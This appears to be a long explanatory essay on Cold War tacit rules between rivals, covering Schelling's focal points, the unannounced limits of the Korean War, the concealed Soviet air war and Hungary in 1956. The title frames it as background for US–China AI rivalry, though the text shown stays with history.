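# Unspoken rules of the Cold War, the long peace, and what could carry over to US–China AI rivalry

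## What an unspoken rule between rivals is

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that developed after their joint victory in the Second World War in 1945 and ended when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Each led an alliance and saw the other's political system as a threat to its own. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and by about 1970 it had roughly matched American military power. The two governments armed and financed opposing sides in other people's wars, but they never openly fought each other. Some historians partly credit unspoken rules, which were limits that each side kept and expected the other to keep without ever agreeing to them in words. Whether such rules could work between Washington and Beijing over artificial intelligence depends partly on how they worked between Washington and Moscow, and the first difficulty is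 defining them.

### The long peace

The historian John Lewis Gaddis gave the period its name in "The Long Peace", a 1986 article that became the title essay of a book the next year. By peace he meant only that the two superpowers did not go to war with each other. In a passage that International Policy Digest quotes, he conceded that this "is not, I daresay, what most of us have in mind". An essay on the website E-International Relations cites a count by Brecher and Wilkenfeld, two scholars of international crises, who found thirty wars and 251 crises in the period. They complained that Gaddis had considered only a direct war between Washington and Moscow. They were right, but his narrow definition lets us ask precisely why two such hostile and well-armed governments never went to war with each other.

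Gaddis gave several reasons. Nuclear weapons made it hard for leaders to feel optimistic about a war, a world with two great powers encouraged caution, and the two economies hardly depended on each other. He also thought that the stability of an international system depends partly "upon the conscious behaviour of the nations" in it, and this is where the rules come in. His list has five:

1. Respect the other side's sphere of influence, the region in which it claims a controlling say.
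2. Avoid direct military confrontation with the other side's forces.
3. Use nuclear weapons only as a last resort.
4. Prefer a predictable anomaly to an unpredictable rational arrangement.
5. Do not try to undermine the other side's leadership.

In a hostile review from February 1988, *The Long Peace, by John Lewis Gaddis*, Joseph Shattan quoted the phrase about anomalies and added "whatever that means". West Berlin is an example. An enclave under Western protection inside communist East Germany made no geographical sense, but everyone knew how it worked, and a tidier settlement would have reopened questions that nobody could be sure of closing again. The rule about leadership fits another of Gaddis's claims, that a great power in decline can turn erratic and that each superpower therefore had a stake in the other's health. He later stated the rule on nuclear weapons more strongly. In his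 biography of the diplomat George Kennan, quoted by History News Network, he wrote that the two powers "would agree tacitly never to use any of them". That is not quite the same as keeping them as a last resort, because a government that does so still wants its rival to believe that it might use them.

Shattan's more serious complaint was that Gaddis, after years in Western archives, knew what American officials thought but much less about what went on in the Kremlin. Shattan argued that Leninist training shaped how Soviet leaders saw the contest. Even if he was wrong about that, American papers can show that American officials believed in a rule, but not whether Soviet officials were following one or holding back for reasons of their own.

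In his 1987 article "The Rules of the Game", Stanley Hoffmann accepted that the superpowers had rules and that these seemed to have sustained the peace between them, but he judged the rules ethically flawed and ultimately unstable. One ethical objection is that respecting a sphere of influence means leaving the people who live in it to the power that controls it.

### Agreeing without talking

Two governments that distrusted each other could arrive at a shared limit without negotiating one. The standard explanation is tacit bargaining, the subject of the third chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In tacit bargaining, the two sides reach a limit through actions and expectations, when there is no open negotiation or when neither side believes what the other says.

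Schelling began with puzzles in which the players' interests don't conflict, and tried them on a few dozen people, a sample he called unscientific. He asked them to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching a partner's choice. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails, so two of them picked at random would match about three times in four. He also showed them a four-by-four grid of squares and asked them to tick the one everybody else would tick. Of 41 people, 24 chose the upper left corner, and all but three of the others chose squares on the same diagonal. In another puzzle, each person had to meet somebody in New York City, with no agreed place or time and no way to get in touch. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and virtually all of those chose noon.

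The puzzle closest to war involves two parachutists who land in unfamiliar country. Each has the same map, but neither knows where the other landed, and they must find each other quickly to be rescued. On the version of the map most like the one Schelling printed, seven out of eight people chose the bridge.

A person solving such a puzzle tries to guess what the other expects her to guess, rather than what the other would like. This reasoning could go on forever, but it stops when both notice something that stands out and see that the other must have noticed it too. Schelling calls such a thing a focal point. Prominence helps, but uniqueness may matter more. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

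These trials were small and had no real stakes, and Schelling suspected that the Grand Central result was partly due to his having found his subjects in New Haven, Connecticut. He wrote that prominence depends on the time, the place and who the people are. This is a weakness in the idea when it is applied to rivals, because two governments with different histories may not find the same things obvious.

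### A game with two acceptable limits

Rivals also disagree about which limit they want. Suppose two armies, North and South, both want to stop short of an all-out fight and could stop at either a river or a ridge. North does better if both stop at the river, and South does better if both stop at the ridge. If they choose different lines, they clash and neither gets anything. The payoffs below come from one of Schelling's games, which used heads and tails instead of a river and a ridge. North's payoff is listed first in each cell.

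| | South chooses the river | South chooses the ridge |
|---|---|---|
| **North chooses the river** | $3, $2 | $0, $0 |
| **North chooses the ridge** | $0, $0 | $2, $3 |

If both expect the river, neither gains by switching alone. South, for example, would give up $2 and get nothing in return. The same is true of the ridge. Game theorists call each of these outcomes a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's.

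Nobody can work out from the payoffs which of the two lines the armies will settle on. The total is $5 either way, and if you swap the names of the two sides and the names of the two lines, the table stays the same. Any argument from the numbers for the river is therefore an equally good argument for the ridge. A third equilibrium treats the two sides alike, with each choosing at random and picking its own favourite line with probability three in five. They then choose the same line in only 12 cases out of 25, and each earns $1.20 on average, which is less than the $2 it could have had by giving way.

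When a game has more than one equilibrium, something outside the payoff table has to determine which one the players choose. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), the economist Roger Myerson writes that anything in the players' shared culture, history or surroundings that draws attention to one equilibrium can make both expect it. Once both expect it, each does best by playing it.

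When Schelling ran the heads-and-tails version, 16 of the 22 players who preferred heads chose it, and so did 15 of the 22 who preferred tails. If every player on one side is paired with every player on the other, those who preferred heads earn about $1.66 on average and those who preferred tails earn $1.25, which is almost exactly what each side would have earned by tossing coins. So nearly the whole gain from coordinating went to the side that convention happened to favour. The others were still right to go along, because given their opponents' choices, heads was worth about $1.45 to them and tails about 82 cents.

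He also gave people a map and put each of them in command of one of two opposing forces. Each had to order troops to a line without talking to the other commander, aiming to take as much ground as possible while avoiding a battle. Fourteen people on each side drew their line exactly along the river. The fifteen who ignored the river drew fourteen different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings of those fifteen across the two sides avoided a clash. Roads might in principle have served as well as the river, but there were several roads.

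Myerson has a related game that is closer to a sphere of influence. Two people meet over a piece of property. If one claims it and the other defers, the claimant gets 9 and the other gets nothing. If both claim it, each loses 1. If everyone recognises one of them as the owner, the other does best to defer, so the recognition sustains itself. If there is no recognised owner and the two behave alike, each claims nine times in ten. Their average gain is then zero, because the losses when both claim cancel out the gains when only one does.

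### From puzzles to wars

Schelling drew two lessons for limited war. The first is that a tacit limit has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. His example is poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies did not use against each other in battle during the Second World War. A rule of "no gas" avoided the questions that "some gas" would have raised about how much, where, and against whom. He saw the same kind of limits in the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, at a coastline, a river, and the line between atomic and other weapons. An army that falls back to a river can plausibly stop there, but if it falls back half a mile further, its opponent has no reason to think it won't fall back another half mile.

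The second lesson is that rivals may have to accept a limit that is unfair to one of them, or a nuisance to both, because it is the only one both can see. A side that holds out for a fairer limit risks letting the fighting spread before the two can find one.

None of this makes restraint likely, as Schelling acknowledged. The Korean War stayed limited, and Germany and the Western Allies left their gas unused. He thought these cases were better evidence for restraint than anything in his puzzles. His analysis is a guide to where rivals will probably find a limit if they find one.

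Rivals leave such limits unspoken partly out of distrust, but one side can also gain from silence. In the late 1950s the United States was considering whether it might answer a local attack with atomic weapons, and its readiness to do so depended on its confidence that the exchange would stay limited. A Soviet government that refused to discuss limits reduced that confidence and so weakened the American threat. But the refusal also meant that the two sides might have no limits ready when they needed them. Schelling's partial solution is for one side to propose limits even if the other won't discuss them. If a parachutist remarks before the jump that he would always head for the highest hill if they get separated, his companion may call the idea stupid but will probably still go to the hill.

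### Telling a rule from other kinds of restraint

In the river-and-ridge game, neither side has any reason to cheat once the line is clear. Many limits between rivals are harder to keep, because breaking them would bring a short-term gain. Myerson shows how such limits can still hold, using two games played one after the other. In the first, two friendly players get 3 each, a player who turns aggressive against a friendly one gets 5, and two aggressive players get 2 each. In the second, two friendly players get 5 each and two aggressive players again get 2 each. If both players stay friendly until somebody is aggressive and are aggressive from then on, cheating in the first game gains a player 2 at once (5 instead of 3) but loses 3 later (2 instead of 5). So neither cheats, but only because each expects the other to notice and change course.

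That expectation makes a limit a rule, though treaties and habits can look much the same from outside. A treaty has an agreed text, and its parties can argue about the wording. Governments can infer an unspoken rule only from conduct, so two of them can hold different ideas of where the limit lies for years before discovering the difference in a crisis. Schelling thought treaties and unspoken rules differed only in degree, since negotiators at a table also hint, manoeuvre and fall back on round numbers and precedents. A habit is regular conduct that carries no such expectation. If a navy that patrols the same waters every spring stops doing so, no foreign government has a grievance.

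Two governments may also hold back because neither would gain anything it wants by acting. The E-International Relations essay relies on this explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union had no disputed common border, no serious quarrel over natural resources and no ethnic minorities that one hoped to reclaim from the other, so on this view they had little to fight about. To the extent that this is right, no rule was needed to prevent war. Sometimes a government refrains from an act because it cannot carry it out.

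A real rule should therefore leave three signs. First, a side forgoes something it could do and would gain from. Second, it expects its rival to do the same. Third, when one side crosses the limit, both act as if a rule has been broken. The injured side protests, retaliates or announces that it is no longer bound, and the offender hides the act or makes excuses for it.

The early nuclear years show how demanding this is. The Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949, so not using one before then was no evidence of restraint. Gaddis, as quoted in the E-International Relations essay, wrote that the United States could have used nuclear weapons "with impunity" for a decade or more and never did. But its leaders had reasons that did not depend on any Soviet promise of restraint. Harry Truman, president until 1953, said that the bomb was for wiping out "women and children and unarmed people" and was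 not an ordinary military weapon. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, worried about allies who expected a war to be fought on their territory. American restraint was real and probably meant giving up an advantage, but it was hardly a rule between rivals when Moscow had nothing comparable to give in return. It could become one only as the Soviet arsenal grew.

Reconnaissance satellites are a clearer example, at least from the time when both powers had weapons that could destroy them. Each power let the other's satellites pass overhead. But Gaddis thought the Soviets meant to tolerate them only in peacetime, so the rule, if it was one, had an unstated condition.

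Breaches are the best evidence of an unspoken rule, but a well-kept rule is rarely broken. Historians then have to rely on near misses, orders that kept forces away from a line, and what officials said in private about how the other side would react. Concealment is also useful evidence, but it is ambiguous because a government may hide an operation either because it knows it is crossing a limit or because the operation works better in secret. These motives are easier to tell apart when the rival finds out and helps to keep the secret.

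## The Korean War and its unannounced limits

During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots, and the American government found out and helped keep the secret. This shared secrecy is unusually good evidence of an unspoken rule, one of several limits that neither side announced.

The war began on 25 June 1950, when communist North Korea invaded South Korea across the 38th parallel, the line along which Washington and Moscow had divided the country in 1945. *Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement* (Lineer, 1993), a US Army thesis that relies mainly on declassified American files, describes the pattern the two powers had followed until then. Each armed and advised its own clients, but neither sent combat forces against the other's. That pattern ended on 30 June, when Truman committed American troops to defend South Korea, an American client, against North Korea, a Soviet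 one. The troops became the core of a force under the United Nations flag. Truman believed this would prevent a third world war and assumed Moscow would keep its own forces out.

### What each side left alone

The United States did not bomb Manchuria, the part of China across the Yalu River from North Korea, even after Chinese armies had crossed the river to fight. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces, wanted to lift this limit. In 1951, according to Slantchev's lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014), he argued for bombing Chinese military and industrial sites, blockading the coast, letting the Nationalist army on Taiwan attack the mainland, and possibly using nuclear weapons. Truman dismissed him on 11 April, after a congressman read out a letter in which MacArthur called for complete victory. The limit helped enemy fighters, which could return to airfields that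 American bombers left alone. According to Soviet articles that Lineer cites, the Soviet fighter corps had its bases in Manchuria, and a third opened in 1952.

Strategists use the word "sanctuary" for territory or bases that a side could attack during a war but leaves alone. The communist side respected sanctuaries too. Its aircraft did not attack Japan, where the Americans had their rear bases, or Pusan, the port in the far south-east of Korea through which supplies reached the front. In September 1950 the defenders held only the area around Pusan, so the port was an obvious target.

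Moscow also kept the fighting on the peninsula by ordering its ships to stay clear of the war zone and sending no ground troops into battle. Its restraint disappointed its allies. According to a history by Robert Simmons that Lineer cites, China and North Korea asked in September 1951 for Soviet military help against American attacks, which included naval bombardment of the North Korean coast, but Moscow held back. This restraint may have been conditional, since the Soviet diplomat M. S. Kapitsa said in 1969 that Moscow had been prepared to send five divisions if North Korea looked likely to fall.

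Neither power used nuclear weapons. This was mostly an American decision, since the United States had far more of them and was losing soldiers in a war it could not win otherwise.

These limits did not hold perfectly. American pilots sometimes chased enemy fighters across the Yalu, and American naval fighters fought Soviet aircraft over the sea. Lineer dates two early air clashes between the powers to 4 September and 8 October 1950. In the second, American planes attacked an airfield on Soviet soil. But a pilot who chased a fighter across the river and then turned back was not proposing a new limit, and neither government took any of these incidents as permission for a general attack on the other side's bases.

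### Lines that both sides could see

Most of these limits were the clear lines that Schelling's theory predicts. He thought the shape of Korea must have helped, because it has water on three sides and a river along most of the fourth. Inside the peninsula, he picked out the 38th parallel and the "waist", the narrow part of North Korea, as lines where the armies might stop. The waist was easier to defend, but he thought its main attraction was that an army could advance or retreat to it without seeming bound to go any further.

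The same reasoning applied to types of aid and weapons. The United States gave the French equipment but no personnel for their war in Indochina, a limit that others could recognise. If it had sent some ground troops, it would have had trouble persuading anyone that it would not send more. In Korea, a limit on the size of atomic weapons or on their targets would have raised the same difficulty, and the only self-evident limit was not to use them at all.

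A limit could also hold because neither side knew what would replace it. If one side broke it, the two might not find and recognise a new one in time to stop the war from spreading. Schelling thought this danger was greatest when a government retaliated somewhere other than where it had been attacked, because its enemy would have no obvious way to tell where the retaliation would end. MacArthur's proposed blockade and bombing of China would have had this defect, whatever their military merits.

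The waist came up again in Washington in the spring of 1953. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, said he would like to be able to threaten to call off the armistice unless the communists accepted a division at the waist. Eisenhower doubted it was worth fighting for. He expected that after a successful offensive the enemy would bring up replacements and the stalemate would resume farther north. The armistice of 27 July 1953 left the two Koreas divided close to the 38th parallel. The waist and the parallel were the two plausible lines by Schelling's reasoning, but the strength of the armies largely decided between them.

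### The warning that failed

The 38th parallel was just as visible in the autumn of 1950, but neither side stopped at it. On 15 September MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, behind the North Korean army, and reversed the course of the war. Late that month China warned that it would attack if American troops moved into North Korea. On 27 September Truman permitted the advance as long as Chinese forces did not resist it, and on 7 October the UN endorsed the unification of Korea. American forces reached the Yalu on 24 November. Two days later China attacked in force, and within three weeks its troops had crossed south over the parallel. Slantchev estimates that more than four-fifths of American casualties in the war came after the decision to go north.

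American officials discounted the warnings partly because they believed that the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, controlled the Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, so they looked to Moscow for signs of what Beijing would do. Moscow had not visibly reacted to the air clashes of September and October, and American intelligence took this as confirmation that it would stay out. A briefing of 12 October, written for Truman's meeting with MacArthur on Wake Island, predicted that the Soviets would intervene only if they had decided for wider reasons to start a global war. Lineer points out that, despite their apparent inaction, the Soviets were deploying combat units to the area at about that time.

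But misreading was only part of the problem. A focal point helps when both sides want to stop, and in the autumn of 1950 neither did. Truman now hoped to unify Korea. According to a study by Christensen that Lineer cites, Mao tried to rule out a stalemate "by seeking the total destruction of American forces in Korea". The 38th parallel became a stopping line only after each side had tried and failed to take the whole peninsula.

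Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises and the Price of Peace*, uses China's entry to argue that a war like this need not be a mistake. In his model, mobilising an army costs money whether or not there is a war, but it also raises the chance of winning one. This makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down, so a government that mobilises commits itself to its threat. A government that doesn't know how much its rival cares about the dispute may send enough troops to make its own threat genuine but too few to make the rival give way. If the rival has done the same, both would now rather fight than retreat, and both know it.

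In the model, the risk of war does not simply rise with the stakes. A government that cares little about the issue does not mobilise, one that cares moderately mobilises and attacks, and one that cares a great deal sends so many troops that its opponent gives up. In this account, uncertainty leads the two sides into a dangerous position, but removing it later does not get them out. If this describes Korea, the Chinese warning mattered most in late September, before American forces had gone north, and a clearer message in November might have changed nothing.

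### Soviet pilots in disguise

Lineer writes that the Soviet 64th Detached Fighter Air Corps fought from November 1950 until the armistice, while Slantchev's lecture notes put the arrival of Soviet pilots in 1951. By mid-1951 the corps had about 26,000 men. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (introduced by Goddard, 2020), the political scientist John Schuessler estimated the number of Soviet personnel in air combat and anti-aircraft roles at 40,000 to 70,000. His estimate probably covers everyone who served over the whole war. He also reported that Soviet records credit these crews with 1,097 enemy aircraft, though air forces often overstate their victories.

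Soviet pilots flew in disguise. *The Russians in MiG Alley* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1991) reports that American airmen who met them called them "honchos" and that suspicions about their nationality lingered for some forty years. American intelligence agencies, unlike the public, were sure the pilots were Soviet. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) quotes memos from late 1951 and early 1952 in which the agencies described a "de facto air war" between UN and Soviet forces over North Korea. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were taking part in the war and that they were flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat missions.

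The Truman administration told the public none of this. In its propaganda it "accused the Soviet Union of every sin except for direct combat involvement", as Lineer puts it. The State Department coordinated the policy of silence about the pilots, which the Eisenhower administration continued. In November 1953, after the war had ended, officials were preparing for a UN debate on atrocities against prisoners of war. An internal note gave agreed figures of up to 20,000 Soviet troops in Korea in the summer of 1951 and up to 10,000 at the end of May 1953. According to the note, the Americans were holding this information back "for rebuttal purposes". In the debate the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge Jr., accused Soviet officers of running the prison camps but did not raise the wider Soviet part in the war.

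In 1989, Soviet veterans began to talk about their part in the war. Interviews and Soviet archives added more details in the early 1990s. Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*, thinks the later American disclosures were arguably the greater surprise. They showed that American officials had known about the Soviet pilots and had worked to keep the secret.

### Why Washington kept Moscow's secret

The political scientist Austin Carson used these records to explain the silence, first in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and then in the book *Secret Wars* (2018). He calls the silence "tacit collusion". In the University of Chicago's *When Governments Share Their Secrets and When They Don't*, he says that the Soviets intervened secretly and the Americans had their own reasons for not exposing them, without the two governments ever sitting down and agreeing to keep the matter secret.

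Carson argues that both governments feared a larger war and that secrecy reduced the risk in two ways. First, if the American public had learned that Soviet pilots were killing American ones, it might have demanded retaliation that Truman could not easily refuse. Second, secrecy let the two governments signal their intentions to each other. By sending its pilots in disguise, Moscow showed that it was willing to fight for North Korea but did not want an open contest with the United States. Washington sent a similar message when it discovered the pilots and said nothing. Shulsky (2019), in a review of *Secret Wars*, describes this as bargaining in which each side pursued its own interests while cooperating to avoid escalation.

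Carson borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to a theatre. The ground war was on stage, where the limits were visible and a breach would have required a response, while the air war was backstage, where the rivals could exceed those limits without an audience. Archival evidence supports at least the premise that Washington was watching closely. According to Winter-Levy, Carson found declassified records in which American policymakers foresaw, and then monitored, the casualties inflicted by covert Soviet and Chinese forces.

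The superpowers broke the rule against direct combat many times over North Korea, yet both acted in public as if it were intact. Lineer concludes that the rule changed to allow combat that each side could plausibly deny. A comparison with international law helps explain why the denial mattered. The legal scholar Alexandra Perina, whom Winter-Levy cites, has argued that acts a state refuses to admit cannot count as evidence of the practice from which customary law develops. Similarly, because neither side admitted the air war, it did not become a public precedent for fighting each other openly.

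The evidence is weakest on Truman's own reasoning. Lineer says the president could have disclosed the Soviet role, done nothing, or concealed it, and thinks disclosure would probably have led to public pressure for a declaration of war. But this is his reconstruction of how Truman's advisers might have seen the choice, and he cites no record of them weighing the options in those terms. The silence of late 1953 is also hard to explain by fear that the Korean War would spread, since the war had ended. By then officials may have been avoiding a wider quarrel with Moscow, or simply following an established policy. They were saving the evidence for a rebuttal, which suggests they felt free to use it if it became useful.

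Carson's reviewers raised broader objections in the roundtable that Goddard introduced. Jessica Weeks, a political scientist, noted that an elected leader who hides a military response may look weak, and that if it leaks, he may also seem to have deceived voters. This was probably less of a problem for Truman than for most presidents, because he was already fighting a large war openly. Schuessler credited Carson's explanation with getting 12 of the 16 interventions in the book right, in both outcome and process, but he saw a tension in it. If everyone knows that a larger war would be a disaster for all sides, it is unclear why hawks at home have so much influence, or why the two governments find it so hard to understand each other. He suspected that the moderate stakes explained much of the pattern, because powers hide their part in wars that they can bear to lose, and he doubted that the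 same pattern would appear in a war over Taiwan.

Lineer takes the opposite view of the stakes, arguing that neither side could accept losing Korea. The memoirs of Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the Soviet Union, support Schuessler's view. Khrushchev recalled that when North Korea faced defeat, Stalin said in effect that he would accept the Americans as neighbours in the Far East and would not send troops to prevent it. But Khrushchev is a poor witness here, because he omitted the thousands of Soviet airmen who fought in the war.

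### Taboo, tradition or prudence

Truman's remark about women and children showed his moral revulsion at the atomic bomb. Discussions under Eisenhower were more practical. In the spring of 1953 the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior advisers, considered six courses of action in Korea. The first was to hold the existing line, two were offensives within Korea, and three would have extended the war beyond it. The administration chose to hold the line, but threatened to use nuclear weapons if the truce talks failed. Council members questioned how effective atomic bombs would be in Korea, and Lineer leaves open whether the threat was real or a tactic to get an armistice.

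These records bear on a continuing dispute about why no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. One explanation is a moral taboo, under which leaders come to see nuclear use as wrong in itself and stop treating it as an ordinary option. Another is prudence, meaning that leaders would use the bomb if they expected to benefit, but they expect retaliation, lost allies or wasted weapons to outweigh the gains. A third is tradition, in which each year of non-use strengthens the expectation that the next will be the same. Leaders who felt a taboo should be reluctant even to discuss the weapon, and leaders following a tradition should worry about the precedent. The discussions among Eisenhower's advisers look mostly like prudence.

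Schelling made the case for a tradition in an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*. He imagined a group of people who would each win a prize if they all wrote down the same limit on the use of nuclear weapons without consulting one another. They could limit the weapons' size, their targets, who might use them or how often. He predicted that people who chose a simple limit on the kind of weapon, such as no nuclear weapons at all, would match others in the group, while few or no answers would match on anything finer. By this argument, the line between nuclear and other weapons matters even to a general who sees no moral difference between them, because he knows that his opponent sees the line too.

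A tradition is a more fragile limit than a river because governments can weaken it by their actions. Schelling suggested that a test ban, or even long discussion of one, would strengthen the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, while using nuclear explosives to move earth on construction projects would weaken it. He thought the first use of nuclear weapons in war would probably destroy most of the inhibition against using them. He therefore advised that a government using them to defend Quemoy, a Nationalist-held island off the Chinese coast, should worry less about the island than about the rules it was setting for later wars.

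The explanations overlap more than the dispute suggests. Schelling thought that ethical standards and public opinion might get part of their force from pointing everybody to the same obvious answer. If so, moral revulsion may have made "no nuclear weapons" the obvious limit, and prudence may have kept leaders to it. Korea came too early to settle the question, because nuclear weapons had gone unused for only five years when the war began, hardly long enough to form a tradition. But the war probably did much to create one, since a nuclear power accepted a stalemate with heavy losses rather than use the bomb.

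### Bargaining or fear

Schelling's critics doubt that bargaining is the right word for this. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine argues that Schelling made war too rational by leaving out passion, chance and the possibility that one side will pay any price, and that governments do many things in war regardless of what the enemy is doing. Its Korean example is the return of prisoners, which both sides treated as non-negotiable while they compromised on most other things. Truce talks broke down over the issue in October 1952. A theory built on shared interests does not easily explain why the two sides would bargain over territory but not over prisoners.

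The more damaging objection is that the limits reflected limited military resources and fear. According to Lineer, Truman's advisers thought the United States was unprepared for a war with the Soviet Union and would need at least two years to rebuild its forces. Stalin was cautious for similar reasons. He went back on a promise to give Chinese troops air support when they crossed the Yalu, and Khrushchev wrote that Stalin was afraid of the United States. Each government might have kept the war inside Korea regardless of what it expected the other to do.

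Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, because the limits held even as American strength grew. Around the turn of 1951 Truman submitted a defence budget of $50 billion, up from $13.5 billion barely six months earlier, and he enlarged the army by half. More than two years later Eisenhower's advisers still rejected the plans to widen the war. They expected "a probable Soviet intervention and the real possibility of a general war", and they feared losing their European allies. Only the worry about Soviet intervention involved a rule between rivals, because it was an expectation about how the other side would respond if the United States crossed a line.

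Fear also has a place in Schelling's account. In his map game, the two commanders' wish to avoid a clash gives them a reason to stop, and the river determines where they stop. But fear doesn't show that a government gave anything up by observing a limit, and the Korean limits differ on this point. The Americans could have bombed Manchuria, and their commander wanted to. It is less clear that the communist side could have done serious damage to Japan or Pusan against American air power, so it may have given up little by holding back there.

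The concealment of the Soviet pilots is the hardest limit to explain by a shortage of military resources. Washington could have exposed them without any extra bombers or divisions, and doing so would have embarrassed Moscow in the middle of a propaganda war. It had the evidence by early 1952 at the latest but kept it quiet, probably because it feared what Americans would demand if they knew.

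## Spheres of influence: Hungary, Czechoslovakia and the Caribbean

The American government had kept quiet about what Soviet forces did in Korea. In 1956 it condemned Soviet forces in Hungary before the United Nations but did not try to stop them, even though it had talked for four years about freeing Eastern Europe from Soviet control.

### Liberation in public and in private

Eisenhower and Dulles campaigned in 1952 on liberating the "enslaved" nations of Eastern Europe and made this official policy early in 1953. The Hungarian historian Csaba Békés, in *Cold War, Détente and the 1956 Hungarian Revolution* (2002), argues that the policy never meant more than words and political pressure. A National Security Council decision of December 1953 showed that Washington had no concrete plan to free the Soviet satellites. By July 1956 the council had accepted that their independence was out of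 reach for the time being, and hoped instead for communist governments with some freedom from Moscow, like Tito's in Yugoslavia. In a draft annex to the July decision, summarised by the Wilson Center, officials wanted American-funded radio stations to keep alive the hope of eventual freedom while "avoiding any incitement to premature revolt".

Poland tested this policy first. On 19 October 1956 Khrushchev flew unannounced to Warsaw to confront the new Polish party leader, Władysław Gomułka, while Soviet units advanced on the city. He called them off because he feared tough resistance and because the Poles assured him that they would remain loyal allies. *The 1956 Hungarian Revolution*, a study by the historian Ronald Landa for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, describes a television interview that Dulles gave that weekend. Dulles doubted that the United States would send troops into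 Poland or East Germany, because doing so "would precipitate a full scale world war". He also said that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, perhaps gave Moscow a technical right to move troops into Poland.

Two days after the interview, students in Budapest marched in sympathy with the Poles. The march became a mass demonstration and then an armed revolt. Imre Nagy, a reformist, returned as prime minister, and the government asked Soviet troops stationed in Hungary to restore order.

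### The Dallas assurance

On 26 October Eisenhower told the National Security Council that Soviet leaders who were losing their satellites might resort to desperate measures, even global war. He recalled that Hitler had fought to the end and pulled Europe down with him. Harold Stassen, his adviser on disarmament, wanted to tell Moscow that the United States would accept a neutral Hungary on the model of Austria. Dulles was wary of a secret approach. In his memorandum of their conversation (1956), he noted that the Russians could publicise it and make the rebels think Washington was dealing with Moscow behind their backs.

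Dulles instead put a weaker assurance in a public speech in Dallas the next day. "We do not look upon these nations as potential military allies," he said, according to the State Department's text of the address (1956). Békés writes that the draft also accepted neutrality and ruled out NATO membership, but that both points were cut at the last moment. On 29 October Dulles told Charles Bohlen, the ambassador in Moscow, to convey the passage privately to Soviet leaders. Eisenhower repeated the assurance in his *Radio and Television Report to the American People* (1956), less than a week before the presidential election.

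According to Landa, the closest thing to a written policy was a paper that Richard Davis of the State Department drafted on 28 October and Dulles approved the next day. Davis warned that any American intervention would cause a major crisis with the Soviet Union and possibly a general war. He also proposed assuring Moscow that Washington would "recognize legitimate Soviet security interests" in its relations with the satellites. This assurance comes close to acknowledging a sphere of influence, but Davis's fear of a general war would have been enough on its own to keep American troops out.

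Moscow does not seem to have treated the Dallas speech as permission to invade. Békés says that Soviet leaders took it as confirmation that the Americans would stay out, but on 30 October, three days after the speech, the Soviet party's ruling Presidium voted unanimously to withdraw Soviet troops from Hungary. That evening the defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, told Bohlen that troops already had orders to leave Budapest, as Bohlen reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1956).

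The Presidium reversed itself the next day. Békés, who used notes of its meetings that became available in the 1990s, argues that it had meant to withdraw only if Nagy could preserve communist rule and keep Hungary in the Soviet bloc. By the end of October neither looked likely. Anastas Mikoyan, the member most reluctant to use force, wanted to wait another ten to fifteen days, but even he said, "We simply cannot allow Hungary to be removed from our camp."

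The assurance may have made an invasion look less risky, but it cannot explain why the Soviet leaders changed their minds between 30 and 31 October. It also gave them little reason to withdraw from Hungary. In a later *Telegram From the Department of State*, American officials doubted that their "professed lack of military interest in Hungary" would impress Moscow, because the United States would still gain politically from a Soviet withdrawal.

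Soviet forces attacked at 4:15 a.m. on 4 November, and Nagy announced the invasion on the radio about an hour later (Byrne 2002). The United States could have armed the rebels covertly or threatened to use tactical nuclear weapons on the supply routes into Hungary. According to the National Security Archive (2017), which published his study, Landa defends Eisenhower's refusal to do either but criticises him for turning down a special meeting of the National Security Council early in the crisis, which made the matter seem less urgent. Békés doubts that the United States could have forced Moscow to give up Hungary by political means, and thinks that any military intervention would probably have led to direct conflict between the superpowers.

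### Guatemala and Santo Domingo

Two years earlier the United States had helped overthrow a government in its own sphere. In June 1954 a rebel force organised by the CIA drove out Jacobo Árbenz, the elected president of Guatemala, whose land reform and communist allies had alarmed Washington. Moscow sent no forces, though it denounced the attack and vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have referred the matter to the Organization of American States, which the United States dominated.

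In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson landed more than 20,000 troops in the Dominican Republic during a civil war, the first open American military intervention in Latin America in over thirty years. On 2 May he claimed that the Organization of American States had a right to assemble a force to prevent another communist government in the hemisphere. As before, Moscow condemned the invasion but did nothing to resist it.

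These cases are weaker evidence of a rule than Hungary is. In 1954 the Soviet Union had no practical way to defend a Central American government against the United States, so it gave up very little by staying out. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argues in *Spheres of Influence* (2015) that Moscow was generally less careful than the West to respect the other side's sphere. It tried to draw countries out of the Western sphere, mostly by economic and ideological means. It went much further in Cuba, the one Caribbean country that it armed and defended.

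Each superpower may have left the other's sphere alone without treating this as part of a bargain. In the October 1956 discussions that Landa describes, American officials don't seem to have relied on any such bargain. They worried about a general war rather than about what Moscow might do in Latin America in return.

### Prague and the American precedent

In August 1968 the Soviet Union and several of its allies invaded Czechoslovakia to end the reforms known as the Prague Spring. The Czechoslovak leaders had promised to stay in the Warsaw Pact, unlike Nagy, who had announced that Hungary was leaving it. Moscow was therefore enforcing a wider claim that it could decide how communist governments ran their own countries. The United States protested but again took no military action.

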